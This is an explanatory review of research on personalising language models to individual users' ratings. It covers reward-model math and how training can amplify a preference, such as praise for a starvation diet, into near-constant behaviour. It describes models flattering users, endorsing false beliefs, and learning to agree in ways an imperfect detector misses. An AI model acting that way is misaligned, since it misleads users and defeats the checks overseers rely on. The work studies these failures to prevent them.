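# Reinforcing extreme or harmful preferences when personalising models on user data

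## What a personalised model learns and what it can reinforce

Developers usually train large language models to give answers that people in general like. Personalisation fits the model to one person instead. A developer can train the model on that person's past choices, or store a description of the person and add it to the model's input with each question. This is useful because people want different answers to the same question. In an example from *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* by Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), a bioethicist who asks about gene editing wants clinical data and a detailed account of the risks, while the general public wants a plain explanation of what the technique does. But people also want things that harm themselves or others, and a method that can fit a model to a preference for short paragraphs can also fit it to those preferences.

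Suppose a company trains an assistant on the ratings of three people. The first gives high marks to answers of a word or two. The second lives on a few hundred calories a day, and gives high marks to answers that praise this diet and low marks to answers that mention its dangers. The third gives high marks to contemptuous descriptions of a particular ethnic group. Because each rating is only a number, the three sets of ratings look much the same on their own.

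### From ratings to behaviour

This kind of training usually starts from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a person chose. Ratings convert easily, since two responses to the same prompt with scores of nine and four make a pair. Developers can also use less direct signals. Guan and colleagues include clicks, social media posts, age and education among these, and observe that direct statements of what a user wants are precise but scarce, while indirect signals are plentiful but noisy. A system that uses indirect signals may therefore act on a wish the user never stated.

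No user will rate every answer that a model might write, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score how much a response will please. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, set out the standard procedure. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

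P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. If the dieter keeps choosing praise over warnings, the score for praise rises, and the language model learns to write more of it.

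Ordinary training pools everyone's preference pairs, so the dieter's choices compete with those of people who preferred the warning. If those people are more numerous, the warning keeps the higher score. Guan and colleagues describe the target of such training as an average over all users' preferences. The usual criticism is that averaging flattens legitimate differences, but it also lets the majority outvote the dieter and the hostile user. A personalised reward model, whose score depends on which user is asking, removes both effects. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) write the score as a function of the prompt, the response and the user, and define the goal as a model that earns the highest expected score from each user separately. Their formula has no term for the content of a user's preference, so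 any limit on that content has to come from elsewhere, such as the shared values that Guan and colleagues would place around all personal preferences.

### Three routes to personalisation

One way to personalise a model is to give each user their own reward model. Training a full one per person is impractical, because it would overfit the handful of comparisons each person provides. Cai and colleagues therefore build each user's reward model as a weighted mixture of two reward functions that all users share, so only the weights are personal. Every user starts with the same weights, which a few examples then adjust. The gains so far are modest. On data from 1,287 people in PRISM, a collection of rated conversations, with about six dialogues per person, their method predicted 65.3% of choices correctly, compared with 64.4% for a single reward model that ignored who the user was. On a dataset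 of Reddit post summaries, with about a hundred examples per person, the figures were 69.6% and 67.8%. A few conversations evidently reveal little about an individual, and a preference probably has to be consistent, or the data plentiful, before this method can learn it.

During training, their method gives extra weight to the people whose choices it predicts worst, so that the majority's preferences don't dominate those of unusual users. That is a reasonable aim, but the weight depends only on the size of the error. If the hostile user's choices were as hard to predict as the terse user's, both would receive the same extra weight.

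Another approach uses a single reward model and conditions it on the user. Along with the prompt and the response, the model receives a written description of the person, a set of their earlier choices, or a vector (a list of numbers) that summarises their past behaviour. A new user then needs no new parameters. Xie and colleagues note that because individual feedback is sparse, developers often also use feedback from groups of users with similar preferences. As a result, someone who resembles the dieter in other respects may get answers fitted to a preference that only the dieter expressed.

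The remaining route changes the model's input rather than its parameters. The developer stores a user profile, or a memory of past conversations, and inserts it ahead of the question. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, tested a simple version in which the prompt opened with up to five earlier questions and the responses that the user had liked or disliked, followed by an instruction to write something similar to the liked ones. Commercial products also work this way. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the systems with a memory that persists between sessions. Because this method needs no training run, something the dieter mentions on Monday can shape an answer on Tuesday, and even careful cleaning of the training data does not prevent it.

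### Extreme preferences and harmful ones

A preference is extreme when it is far from what most other users want on the same dimension. The terse user's preference is extreme because hardly anyone wants one-word answers to everything. It is also harmless, except on the occasional question about drug doses that needs more than one word to answer.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded the responses in three datasets of human choices for how far each one validated the user. The preferred response was more often the more validating of the pair, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers choose, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. In all three, the most common result was a tie. The preference for validation is thus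 ordinary and rather weak, and much of it is reasonable, since users are often right. The harm comes from what the paper calls inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim, a preference or a self-assessment that it should correct or qualify. Where a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin in favour of validation grew to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but fell to −2.3 in Community Alignment. How much people reward validation seems to depend a good deal on who is choosing and what they are asked to judge.

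Even a preference about style can work against the person who holds it. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes a tutor that adapts its style to students' choices, and the paper's ethics statement acknowledges that the style a student prefers may not be the one that best supports learning.

Some rare preferences are also harmful. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) mentions people whose extreme ideologies endanger themselves or others, and the hostile user may be one of them. But whether a preference is rare depends on whose ratings the company collects. If they come from a forum where contempt for that ethnic group is normal, the hostile user becomes an average member, and a search for outliers will miss this user and flag the terse one. Identifying harmful preferences therefore requires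 a standard from outside the data. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours personalisation, proposes that systems refuse to adapt to preferences for misinformation, harmful content or violations of other people's rights.

### A common precaution

A developer can restrict the kinds of preference that enter the data instead of judging preferences one at a time. The full precaution is to admit only preference dimensions that are balanced and unrelated to identity. A preference dimension is one way users' wishes differ, such as length or tone. It is balanced when it has two acceptable poles and users across the dataset prefer each equally often. It is identity-related when it concerns, or correlates closely with, an aspect of who someone is, such as religion, ethnicity, gender or political allegiance.

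Researchers have put parts of this into practice, though not always for the same reason. *From Weights to Words* (2026) includes a prompt, not used in its deployed studies, for generating dimensions with a language model. Each dimension must be a real trade-off in which real people favour each pole, not a contrast between high and low quality, but the poles need not have equal numbers of supporters. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) removes demographic, identity and financial information from its list of preferences to protect privacy. The remaining preferences include everyday tastes in food, fitness and beauty, and more specialised ones such as attitude to medical risk and coping strategies.

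The hostile user's preference clearly fails the identity test. The terse user's preference passes, provided that the dataset contains as many people who want long answers. The dieter's preference is harder to handle. Neither food nor the choice between an encouraging and a critical tone counts as identity on this list, so someone has to notice that an encouraging tone is unacceptable when it would encourage starvation, even though the tone dimension looks balanced. The same problem arises in *PRISM-X* (2026), whose two-pole dimensions come from participants' own descriptions. One dimension concerns how much an assistant should say. Another concerns where it should refuse and how far it should avoid potentially harmful content, which is a matter of safety even if users divide evenly over it.

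*Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) followed the identity part of the precaution by studying interests, personality traits and needs instead of race or gender. According to its ethics section, a model trained on these supposedly safe descriptions could still give harmful responses when prompted to, and would confirm a user's existing view if the user asked for material that agreed with it.

### Three senses of "reinforce"

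Warnings about personalisation often say that it reinforces preferences, but "reinforces" can refer to three different events. Suppose the dieter chose the praising response in 70 of 100 pairs.

Reproduction means that the model caters to the preference as strongly as the data express it. A tester can observe this by asking the model new questions about the diet and finding praise in about 70 of 100 answers, matching the data. The tester should also run the same test on the model before personalisation, because a model that already praised the diet 70 times in 100 may have learned nothing from the dieter.

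Amplification means that the model expresses the preference more often or more strongly than the data do. The model would show it by giving praise in 95 answers out of 100, or by praising more fervently than any response the dieter chose. Detecting either requires comparing text the model has generated with the choices in the data.

Entrenchment is a change in the person, in which the dieter comes to hold the preference more firmly because of the model's responses. Examining the model alone cannot establish that this has happened. A researcher would have to measure the dieter's attachment to the plan before and after some weeks of use, and compare the change with that of similar people randomly assigned to an assistant without personalisation. Without that comparison, the researcher could not rule out that a friend, a website or the passage of time caused the change. Entrenchment also does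 not require amplification. Reproducing the preference faithfully every day for a year might be enough, while a grossly exaggerated answer might put the dieter off.

Papers that introduce personalisation methods tend to raise these dangers in a closing statement on ethics or limitations. *PAFO* (2026), which tries to serve under-represented tastes better, warns that if the data contains harmful preferences, a personalised reward model may learn and preserve them more effectively. Cai and colleagues warn that a reward model trained only on one user's past feedback may "overfit to prior judgments and amplify preference extremes", and add that their method does not explicitly enforce safety constraints. Zollo and colleagues warn of filter bubbles "potentially reinforcing political beliefs and biases" and of loops in which the model and the user shape each other's behaviour. The ethics statement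 of *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) mentions addictive use.

These are the expectations of people who know the methods well, so they deserve some weight, but they are not findings. Zollo and colleagues scored each answer by how well it pleased its intended simulated user. Those users' preferences never change, so entrenchment could not have appeared. Cai and colleagues counted how often the reward model gave the higher score to the response the user had chosen, without generating any text. A reward model that has learned the dieter's taste for praise counts as accurate on this measure. The measure also does not depend on the gap between the two scores, so a reward model that exaggerated the taste tenfold would get the same result.

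## How training magnifies a preference found in the data

Suppose people choose the more flattering of two responses 60% of the time. The mathematics of training implies that a model trained on those choices, with commonly used settings, will flatter in 98% of its answers, even if nobody makes a mistake. The reward model converts the share of choices into a score, and the rest of the training maximises that score rather than matching the original 60%.

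The figure is realistic. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, two of the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, the more validating response won about 59% of the comparisons where the two responses weren't equally validating.

### From a share of choices to a share of answers

Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference between two rewards gives the gap that best explains an observed share p:

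r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a share of 60%, the gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume nothing else affects the score, so every flattering response scores 0.405 more than every plain one.

The developer now trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, give the usual objective, which amounts to maximising

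average reward − beta × KL(new model, starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and beta sets the price of departing. Write q for the share of flattering answers after training and q₀ for the share before. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(q₀ / (1 − q₀)) + 0.405 / beta

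However many responses are possible, the new probability of each is still proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / beta). Halving beta therefore squares the factor by which training multiplies the odds of flattery. The table gives the result for a few cases.

| Share in the choices | Share in the starting model | Beta = 1 | Beta = 0.5 | Beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
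| 60% | 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 70% | 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

In the first and third rows, at beta 1, the model flatters exactly as often as people chose flattery. This match depends on the starting model being evenly split. The penalty ties the trained model to the starting model, not to the data, so there is no general reason for the trained model to settle at the share that people chose. The third row is the dieter who picked praise in 70 of 100 pairs. For that dieter, a beta of about 0.29 gives a model that praises the diet in 95 of 100 answers.

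Kim and colleagues used values well below that, with a beta of 0.1 for some methods and 0.01 for another. They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. Each training stage made only one pass over the data, so their models may not have reached the optimum that the formula describes.

Some developers leave the language model unchanged and use the reward model to choose among its answers. In this method, called best-of-N, the language model drafts N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. If the score depends only on flattery and each draft has a 50% chance of being flattering, the system returns a flattering answer unless all N drafts are plain. With four drafts, it returns a flattering answer 94% of the time. Only the order of the scores matters, so this rate is the same whether people chose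 flattery in 51% of comparisons or in 99%.

### Ten choices out of ten

Using data from only one person makes the problem worse. Suppose the dieter has rated only ten pairs and chose praise every time. Training adjusts the reward gap to make these choices as probable as possible. A gap of 2 gives ten straight choices of praise a probability of 28%, a gap of 5 gives 94% and a gap of 10 gives 99.95%. A larger gap always fits better, so no finite gap is best. In practice, training stops at some finite gap, but its size then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which have nothing to do with the dieter.

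Choosing praise ten times out of ten is also weaker evidence than it seems that a person always prefers it. Someone who chooses praise 80% of the time in the long run has an 11% chance of choosing it ten times in a row, and a company with thousands of users will have many such records.

A prior, which is an assumption about the gap made before any data arrive, keeps the estimate finite. A simple prior adds one imaginary choice in each direction. The record becomes eleven to one, the gap becomes ln 11, or about 2.40, and the model estimates that the dieter will choose praise 92% of the time. This estimate is much closer to what ten choices can establish. But the prior does little about the second stage. From an even start, a gap of 2.40 produces praise in 99% of answers when beta is 0.5, and in practically all of them when beta is 0.1. A developer who wants the model to follow sparse personal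 data cautiously has to consider both the prior and beta.

In pooled training, other people's choices serve as the prior. Suppose the dieter's ten choices, all for praise, are combined with ninety from other people, thirty for praise and sixty for the warning. Praise then wins 40% of the comparisons, and its gap is −0.405. At beta 0.1, the trained model praises the diet in about 2% of its answers. Training magnifies preferences just as strongly here, but it magnifies the group's preference for the warning, whereas personalised training magnifies the dieter's preference for praise.

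### Whether balanced data prevents it

Balancing the data, one half of the common precaution, prevents this magnification in a pooled model. If people prefer each pole of a dimension equally often, the gap is ln 1, or zero, and stays zero at any value of beta. But the balance has to be close. A 52 to 48 split looks harmless in an audit, but at beta 0.1 it moves an evenly divided model to 69% in favour of the more popular pole.

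Balance across users gives a personalised reward model much less protection. Suppose half the users in a dataset always choose an encouraging tone and the other half always choose a critical one. The dataset as a whole is balanced, but each user always makes the same choice, so the best-fitting gap between the rewards for the two tones is unbounded for every user.

The developer must then rely on the other condition, that both poles are acceptable, and they must stay acceptable when training exaggerates them. An assistant that leans towards encouragement still sometimes criticises a bad plan, but one that encourages 98% of the time hardly ever does, and it will encourage the dieter too.

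### Which traits become more common

So far the score has depended on one trait. Real scores mix many qualities, and flattering answers may be better or worse than plain ones in other respects. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a trait becomes more common in this general case. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the two-stage training described above. By sycophancy they mean endorsing a false belief that the user's message conveys. Their algebra holds for any trait, however, including contempt for an ethnic group. (They write beta for the reciprocal of the quantity used here, so in their paper a larger beta means stronger optimisation.)

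Their first theorem states that the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between the trait and exp(reward / beta), divided by the average of exp(reward / beta). Both are taken over the responses that the starting model would write. When the trait is either present or absent, this becomes

change = q₀ × (1 − q₀) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(reward / beta) among responses with the trait, m₀ is the same average among responses without it, and Z is the average over all responses. The trait becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. They call any such increase over the starting model amplification. In the narrower sense of exceeding the data, the second row of the table shows amplification only at beta 0.1.

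The factor q₀ × (1 − q₀) is small when the starting model nearly always or nearly never shows the trait. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has almost nothing to amplify in a model that is confident of its own answer whatever the user believes. This is right when the penalty is heavy, but the protection weakens as beta falls. With the 60% preference, training raises the share of flattering answers from 1% to 1.5% at beta 1, and from 1% to 37% at beta 0.1.

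The averages m₁ and m₀ are awkward to work with, but when beta is large and training moves the model only slightly, comparing ordinary mean rewards gives an approximation. The trait becomes more common if responses that show it score higher on average than responses that don't. Anyone with a reward model can check this by scoring a sample of each kind.

The approximation can fail badly when optimisation is stronger. Suppose four in five of the answers that praise the diet are tactful and beat a warning in 65% of comparisons, while the remaining fifth are grotesque and win only 5%. Praise then scores 0.09 lower than warnings on average, because the few large losses outweigh the many small wins. Judging by the mean, praise should become rarer, and with a very large beta it does. But a model that starts with equal shares of praise and warnings moves to 60% praise at beta 1 and 73% at beta 0.5,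 because training favours the tactful answers and drops the grotesque ones. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a few corrections with very high scores reverse a trend towards agreement. An auditor should therefore compare the highest-scoring responses of each kind as well as the means.

Only comparisons between a response with the trait and one without it can create a gap in mean reward. Shapira and colleagues summarise these mixed pairs by converting each win probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and averaging the results. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, this average equals the gap. If they follow it only roughly, the average must exceed a threshold, which grows with the error, for its sign to be reliable. With win probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of two percentage points, the threshold is 0.22, roughly the average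 if the response with the trait had a 55.5% chance of winning every mixed pair.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn to favour agreement with the user from data covering both sides of an issue. Suppose a dataset contains as many left-wing users as right-wing ones, and each chooses the response that takes their side. The gap for political slant is zero, but users have chosen the agreeing response every time. A developer who only balances the slant of the responses will miss this, and has to check separately whether the chosen response matches the view in the prompt.

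They also conjecture that ratings by the person who wrote the prompt would produce more sycophantic reward models than ratings by independent people. Raters may favour responses that match their own beliefs, and people who rate answers to their own questions usually hold the beliefs those questions express. The paper does not test this conjecture, but it matters for personalised training, which relies on users rating answers to their own prompts.

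### A check on public reward models

The theory does not establish how often real reward models score agreement above correction. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added either a mistaken suggestion, such as a wrong answer the user thinks may be right, or a challenge asking the model whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

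Agreeing responses had a higher mean score than corrective ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones did no better.

They then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different language model. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward model had scored it higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers, which makes this result less surprising. The test does show that a gap measured on staged responses carries over to responses that a model writes without such instructions. A published model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the model it was trained from, but this comparison covers only one pair of models and does not isolate the reward gap as the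 cause.

The instructions to support the user probably also made responses sound warmer and more assured, and a reward model could favour them for that reason. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the agreement was also harmless. In one of the prompts they print, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The 30% to 40% figure suggests that such gaps are common, but the exact range deserves little weight.

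### Subtracting the gap

If the reward favours a trait too much, the developer can deduct something for it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the user's belief is false and the response endorses it. In the notation used here, the penalty is

beta × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that is negative. In the opening example it comes to 0.405, which cancels the gap and leaves the model flattering half the time, as it did before training. They prove that, among all models in which the trait is no more common than at the start, this one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Closeness here is again measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The aim is to remove the increase and keep as much as possible of whatever else the training taught.

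Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts, so the paper also describes a single penalty for all prompts. This keeps the trait's average level across prompts from rising, though the trait can still grow on particular prompts.

The correction guarantees only that training will not increase endorsement, so a model that endorsed the starvation diet in 70 answers out of 100 before training may go on doing so. It also requires a way to identify prompts that contain a false belief and a detector that recognises endorsement. Training against an imperfect detector teaches the model to agree in ways that the detector misses, such as selective framing. Shapira and colleagues did not try the correction in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and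 reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. That result supports the general approach but does not test the minimal penalty.

For ordinary personal preferences, holding the model at its starting point would defeat the purpose, because the terse user wants shorter answers than the starting model gives. By the same algebra, the penalty can instead be set so that the trained model matches the share in the user's own choices. With a 60% preference, an even start and a beta of 0.1, a penalty of 0.365 leaves the trained model at 60%. The model would then reproduce the preference instead of amplifying it. This remains a calculation until someone trains a model this way, and any error in the estimate of the user's share would carry over into the result.

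Shapira and colleagues admit that all these results assume ideal conditions. Their reward model has unlimited data and can represent any pattern of scores, and their language model reaches the exact optimum. Actual training meets neither condition. It can also introduce new errors, as when a model learns to produce responses that score well for reasons no rater intended.

### A training run with slanted rubrics

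Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models to test whether short sets of grading instructions, called rubrics, written to promote pleasant values would make a model agree with people when it shouldn't. A language model took the place of human raters and used a rubric to score each response from 1 to 5.

They chose the values to make this likely. They had a language model rate 3,602 labels, drawn from a catalogue of values seen in real conversations with AI systems, for their risk of encouraging sycophancy. They then tested 200 candidates on 20 scenarios, asking which of two responses a judge devoted to each candidate value would prefer. From the highest scorers they picked 20 distinct values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. Another model wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. Even so, the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding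 contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A second rubric for each value rewarded the opposite, usually accuracy and a willingness to disagree.

Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, was trained in separate runs, one for each of the 40 rubrics and one for a neutral rubric. The training method, GRPO, has the model write eight responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. It divides the difference between each response's score and that average by the spread of scores in the group, so a rubric that favours agreement only slightly can still have a sizeable effect when the eight responses are otherwise alike.

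After 10 steps, models trained on rubrics that promoted a value showed inappropriate agreement 0.34 percentage points more often than models trained on rubrics that opposed it. The gap grew to 1.07 points at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, when the averages were 39.88% and 36.93%. By then it was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. Training on the neutral rubric gave 37.89%, so promoting the values accounts for about two points of the gap and opposing them for about one. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. The main result is therefore evidence that a slanted rubric can change behaviour, but it doesn't show how often rubrics in use are slanted.

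#### How the grader worked

These percentages depend on an automatic grader. Each of the roughly 3,300 test messages was written to make agreement tempting and contains a claim labelled in advance for how well founded it is. A language model places each response in one of seven categories, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and fixed rules use the category and the label to decide whether the response counts as inappropriate agreement. The scheme has separate labels for religious or value-based claims and for personal experience, so the grader does not have to call these true or false. The grader can also catch responses that comply without comment, such as drafting a document that exaggerates the user's qualifications.

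Three of the paper's authors labelled 299 responses and discussed their disagreements before finalising their labels. The grader matched the majority label on 92% of the responses. In all 24 disagreements, the grader reported inappropriate agreement and the human majority did not. The grader also matched the consensus of five experts on 93% of a separate set of 99 examples. It therefore rarely misses a case but applies a wider definition than people do, so the absolute rates it reports are probably too high. When three language models each graded a large set of human-preference data, any two of them agreed on only 71% to 78% of responses.

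A gap of three points is small beside an error rate of 8%, but it is credible because the grader was not told which rubric had trained which model, so mistakes that affect both sides equally cancel out. The gap also went in the same direction for all 20 values, which is hard to attribute to chance. Part of it would still come from the grader if the value-promoting rubrics made the models sound warmer and the grader tends to flag warm but borderline answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that errors of this sort are possible.

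#### Why three points and 98% are compatible

On the log-odds scale that the theory uses, a rise from 50% to 98% is a change of 4.05, while a difference of three points is a change of about 0.12, a thirtieth as much. Most of this gap arises because the two figures measure different things.

The 98% figure describes a model that has finished training, but the experiment stopped at 1,000 steps with a very low learning rate. At 16 prompts a step, it had used only about half of its 30,823 prompts. The gap nearly doubled between steps 500 and 1,000 and showed no sign of levelling off. The data don't show whether it would have kept growing for a long time or stopped soon after.

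The theoretical example also makes flattery the only thing that affects the score. In the experiment, the judge compared whole responses to ordinary prompts, many of which gave the model nothing false to agree with. Only some of the training was therefore relevant to the behaviour the test measured.

Nobody measured how often the judge preferred inappropriate agreement during training, so the experiment has no equivalent of the 60% to compare with the 39.88%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the growing gap as amplification, which is accurate in the sense that training strengthened a tendency in the rubric. It remains unknown whether the trained model agreed more often than its judge would have chosen. A developer can use the formula to predict which way a biased reward will push the model and what makes the push stronger, but has to test the model during training to learn how far it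 has moved.

### Repeated rounds

Many developers train in rounds. In each round, the model writes pairs of responses to new prompts, an automatic judge picks the better one of each pair, and the developer trains the model on the results. Each round usually starts from the previous round's model, so the penalty for moving away from the starting model covers only that round's change. If the reward gap stays fixed, the changes in log-odds add up across rounds. At beta 1, a single round only reproduces a 60% preference, but two rounds raise it to 69%, three to 77% and four to 84%.

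The judging step can add to this. In the methods that Kim and colleagues compare, the judge labels whichever response it scores higher as the winner. If people preferred flattery 60% of the time and the judge has learned to score it slightly higher, flattery wins every otherwise equal comparison in the next round. The new labels are then unanimous, so the gap is unbounded, as it was with the dieter's ten choices.

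Kim and colleagues measured such drift in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Mistral family. They trained it on 10,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by GPT-4 rather than by people, and then ran four rounds with 5,000 new prompts each. They defined five features in each of five areas to describe what the responses catered to. The style features, for example, were clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. GPT-4o judged which feature was most prominent in each response. By the last round, the mix of features under two standard methods had moved well away from the initial model's. Answers also grew longer, from an average of 1,409 characters in the initial model to 1,709 under one method and 2,412 under the other.

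The proposed remedy, Preference Feature Preservation, fixes the mix of preference features in advance. GPT-4o infers which features explain the choices in the original pairs. A small classifier learns to predict suitable features for a new prompt, and an adjustment step corrects its predictions so the overall mix matches the original pairs. GPT-4o then writes the assigned features into an instruction placed before the prompt, and the language model trains on responses written under that instruction.

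The adjustment matters because the classifier also magnifies preferences. Depth was the leading feature of informativeness in 65% of the original pairs, but the classifier predicted it for 82% of prompts before adjustment and 61% after. For users with a novice's background knowledge, the figures were 11% in the original pairs, 7% before adjustment and 12% after. Without the adjustment, a minority's needs would have been underrepresented even before the language model was trained.

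The method kept the mix close to the original over four rounds, and average length rose only from 1,135 characters to 1,187. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length, it won 15.2% of comparisons, against 14.2% and 13.1% for the standard methods. Over repeated evaluations, it averaged 14.6% and the better of the standard methods averaged 13.2%. Kim and colleagues also checked how often the model's implied preferences matched human judgements of which response was more harmless or more honest. With their method, agreement rose from 47% to 73% on harmlessness and from 63% to 81% on honesty, while with the standard methods it fell on both. Drift towards popular features seems to have made those models less safe, at least on this test.

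The method shows that drift across rounds is avoidable, but it has two limits for personalised models. It preserves the mix across the whole population, so it could keep a dimension balanced overall without restraining what the model learns about any one user. It also preserves only the 25 features on its list, and Kim and colleagues warn that a predefined list cannot remove every bias. Praise for a starvation diet, for example, is not on the list and could increase from round to round while all 25 features stayed stable.

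## Choosing which preferences the model may adapt to

Kim and colleagues used their list of 25 features to specify what a model should keep from its original data. A developer can also use a list to specify what a personalised model may learn about its users. The model can then adapt to each person on the listed dimensions, while everything else stays as it was after pooled training. Developers need to choose the list before they collect data, and the common precaution of excluding identity applies at this stage.

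Restricting the list of preferences a model may adapt to doesn't reduce amplification, but it limits the damage amplification can do. Training can turn a 60% preference into a 98% habit, and a developer can't predict exactly how far a particular run will go. If the list contains only length, style and level of expertise, a run that goes too far produces an assistant that is too curt or too technical, and the user will probably notice and ask for something else. If the list also allows contempt for an ethnic group, a run that goes too far gives a hostile user an assistant that expresses that contempt at nearly every opportunity, and some of that text will reach other people.

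A list of permitted dimensions is also easier to get right than a list of forbidden preferences. The developer doesn't have to anticipate every harmful preference, such as wanting a starvation diet, because anything unlisted is excluded by default. This works only if training adapts the model to nothing outside the list. A reward model trained on ordinary preference pairs learns whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, including differences on unlisted dimensions. The developer therefore has to build pairs that differ only on permitted dimensions, or describe users to the model only in permitted terms.

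Identity gets special treatment partly because hostility between groups tends to form along identity lines, and partly because adapting to it can also harm people whose views are not extreme. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, warn that a model that relies on similar users, or on assumptions about demographics and location, may put people into categories they never agreed to. They also point out that a model that reinforces one person's bias leaves that person with a faulty picture of the world, and that doing this to millions of people polarises society.

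### Who sets the limits

Kirk and colleagues regard the limits of personalisation as a contentious value judgement. They think a user might acceptably have a rebellious or "anti-woke" assistant, but not a racist or extremist one. Their proposal is mainly about who should set these limits. The law rules out some content for everyone, such as child abuse material and incitement to genocide. Each organisation then sets its own limits within the law, so one developer might let a model take on far-right or far-left values while another keeps it near the political centre. Users decide the rest within those limits, such as reading level and style.

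Under an earlier version of the proposal, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), the company that supplies the language model must block content that is very likely to be illegal. That company, or another that builds an application on the model, can then add its own restrictions on what the model may do. It can also add requirements, such as presenting several viewpoints when a user asks whether cannabis should be legal.

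Requirements are useful in the dieter's case. If the company only forbids praise for the diet, the assistant can still give the dieter a meal plan without comment. Requiring every answer about very low calorie intake to mention the dangers restores the content that the dieter's ratings removed. *Personalisation within bounds* also suggests that a request that breaks a company's own rules, but not the law, could get a careful warning or an offer of support instead of a refusal. That is probably the better response to someone who is barely eating.

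The company with our three users can't rely much on the law to decide which preferences its model may adapt to. Some of what the hostile user wants may be illegal, depending on the country and on whether it includes threats. Praise for a diet is unlikely to be illegal anywhere, so the company has to decide for itself, and political philosophers offer conflicting advice. Kirk and colleagues read Mill's harm principle as allowing any personalisation that harms nobody else, which would let the model praise the diet. They think Sandel and Habermas would ask whether a personal choice also serves the common good.

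Leaving identity out altogether is stricter than anything in this scheme. A company that does this gives up some lawful uses, such as an assistant that shares its user's political outlook, but it doesn't have to judge such uses one at a time.

### Three classes of preference

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Cristina Gârbacea sorts preferences by whom they affect. A model may adapt freely to preferences about style, tone, length, format, register and level of expertise, because these mainly affect the person who holds them. When it deals with value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable users or emotionally charged situations, it may adapt only with safeguards. Users must be able to see and correct what the model has learned about them, and the developer must prevent the model from reinforcing harmful patterns. The model must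 treat factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties the same way for every user.

The terse user's preference belongs in the free class and the hostile user's in the forbidden one. The dieter's is also forbidden under the paper's text, which rules out adapting to preferences for content that could harm the users themselves as well as others. The paper's summary table omits harm to users, but a developer needs the wider rule. Starvation harms only the dieter, so a rule about effects on others would allow the assistant to praise it. Even the narrower rule would require the assistant to keep its warnings, since they are safety-critical information.

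Gârbacea classifies kinds of behaviour, and most topics involve several kinds. The table applies her classes to some borderline topics.

| Topic | Free to learn | Only with safeguards | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Short answers to everyday questions | Short answers about medicines | Leaving out a maximum dose |
| Diet | Quick recipes, favourite ingredients | Calorie targets | Praise for a starvation diet |
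| Religion | None | Food, dress and holidays, as the user describes them | Contempt for other faiths |
| Political slant | None | Which side's arguments come first | False claims that suit one side |
| Warmth | Friendly wording | Comforting a distressed user | Agreeing with a false claim |

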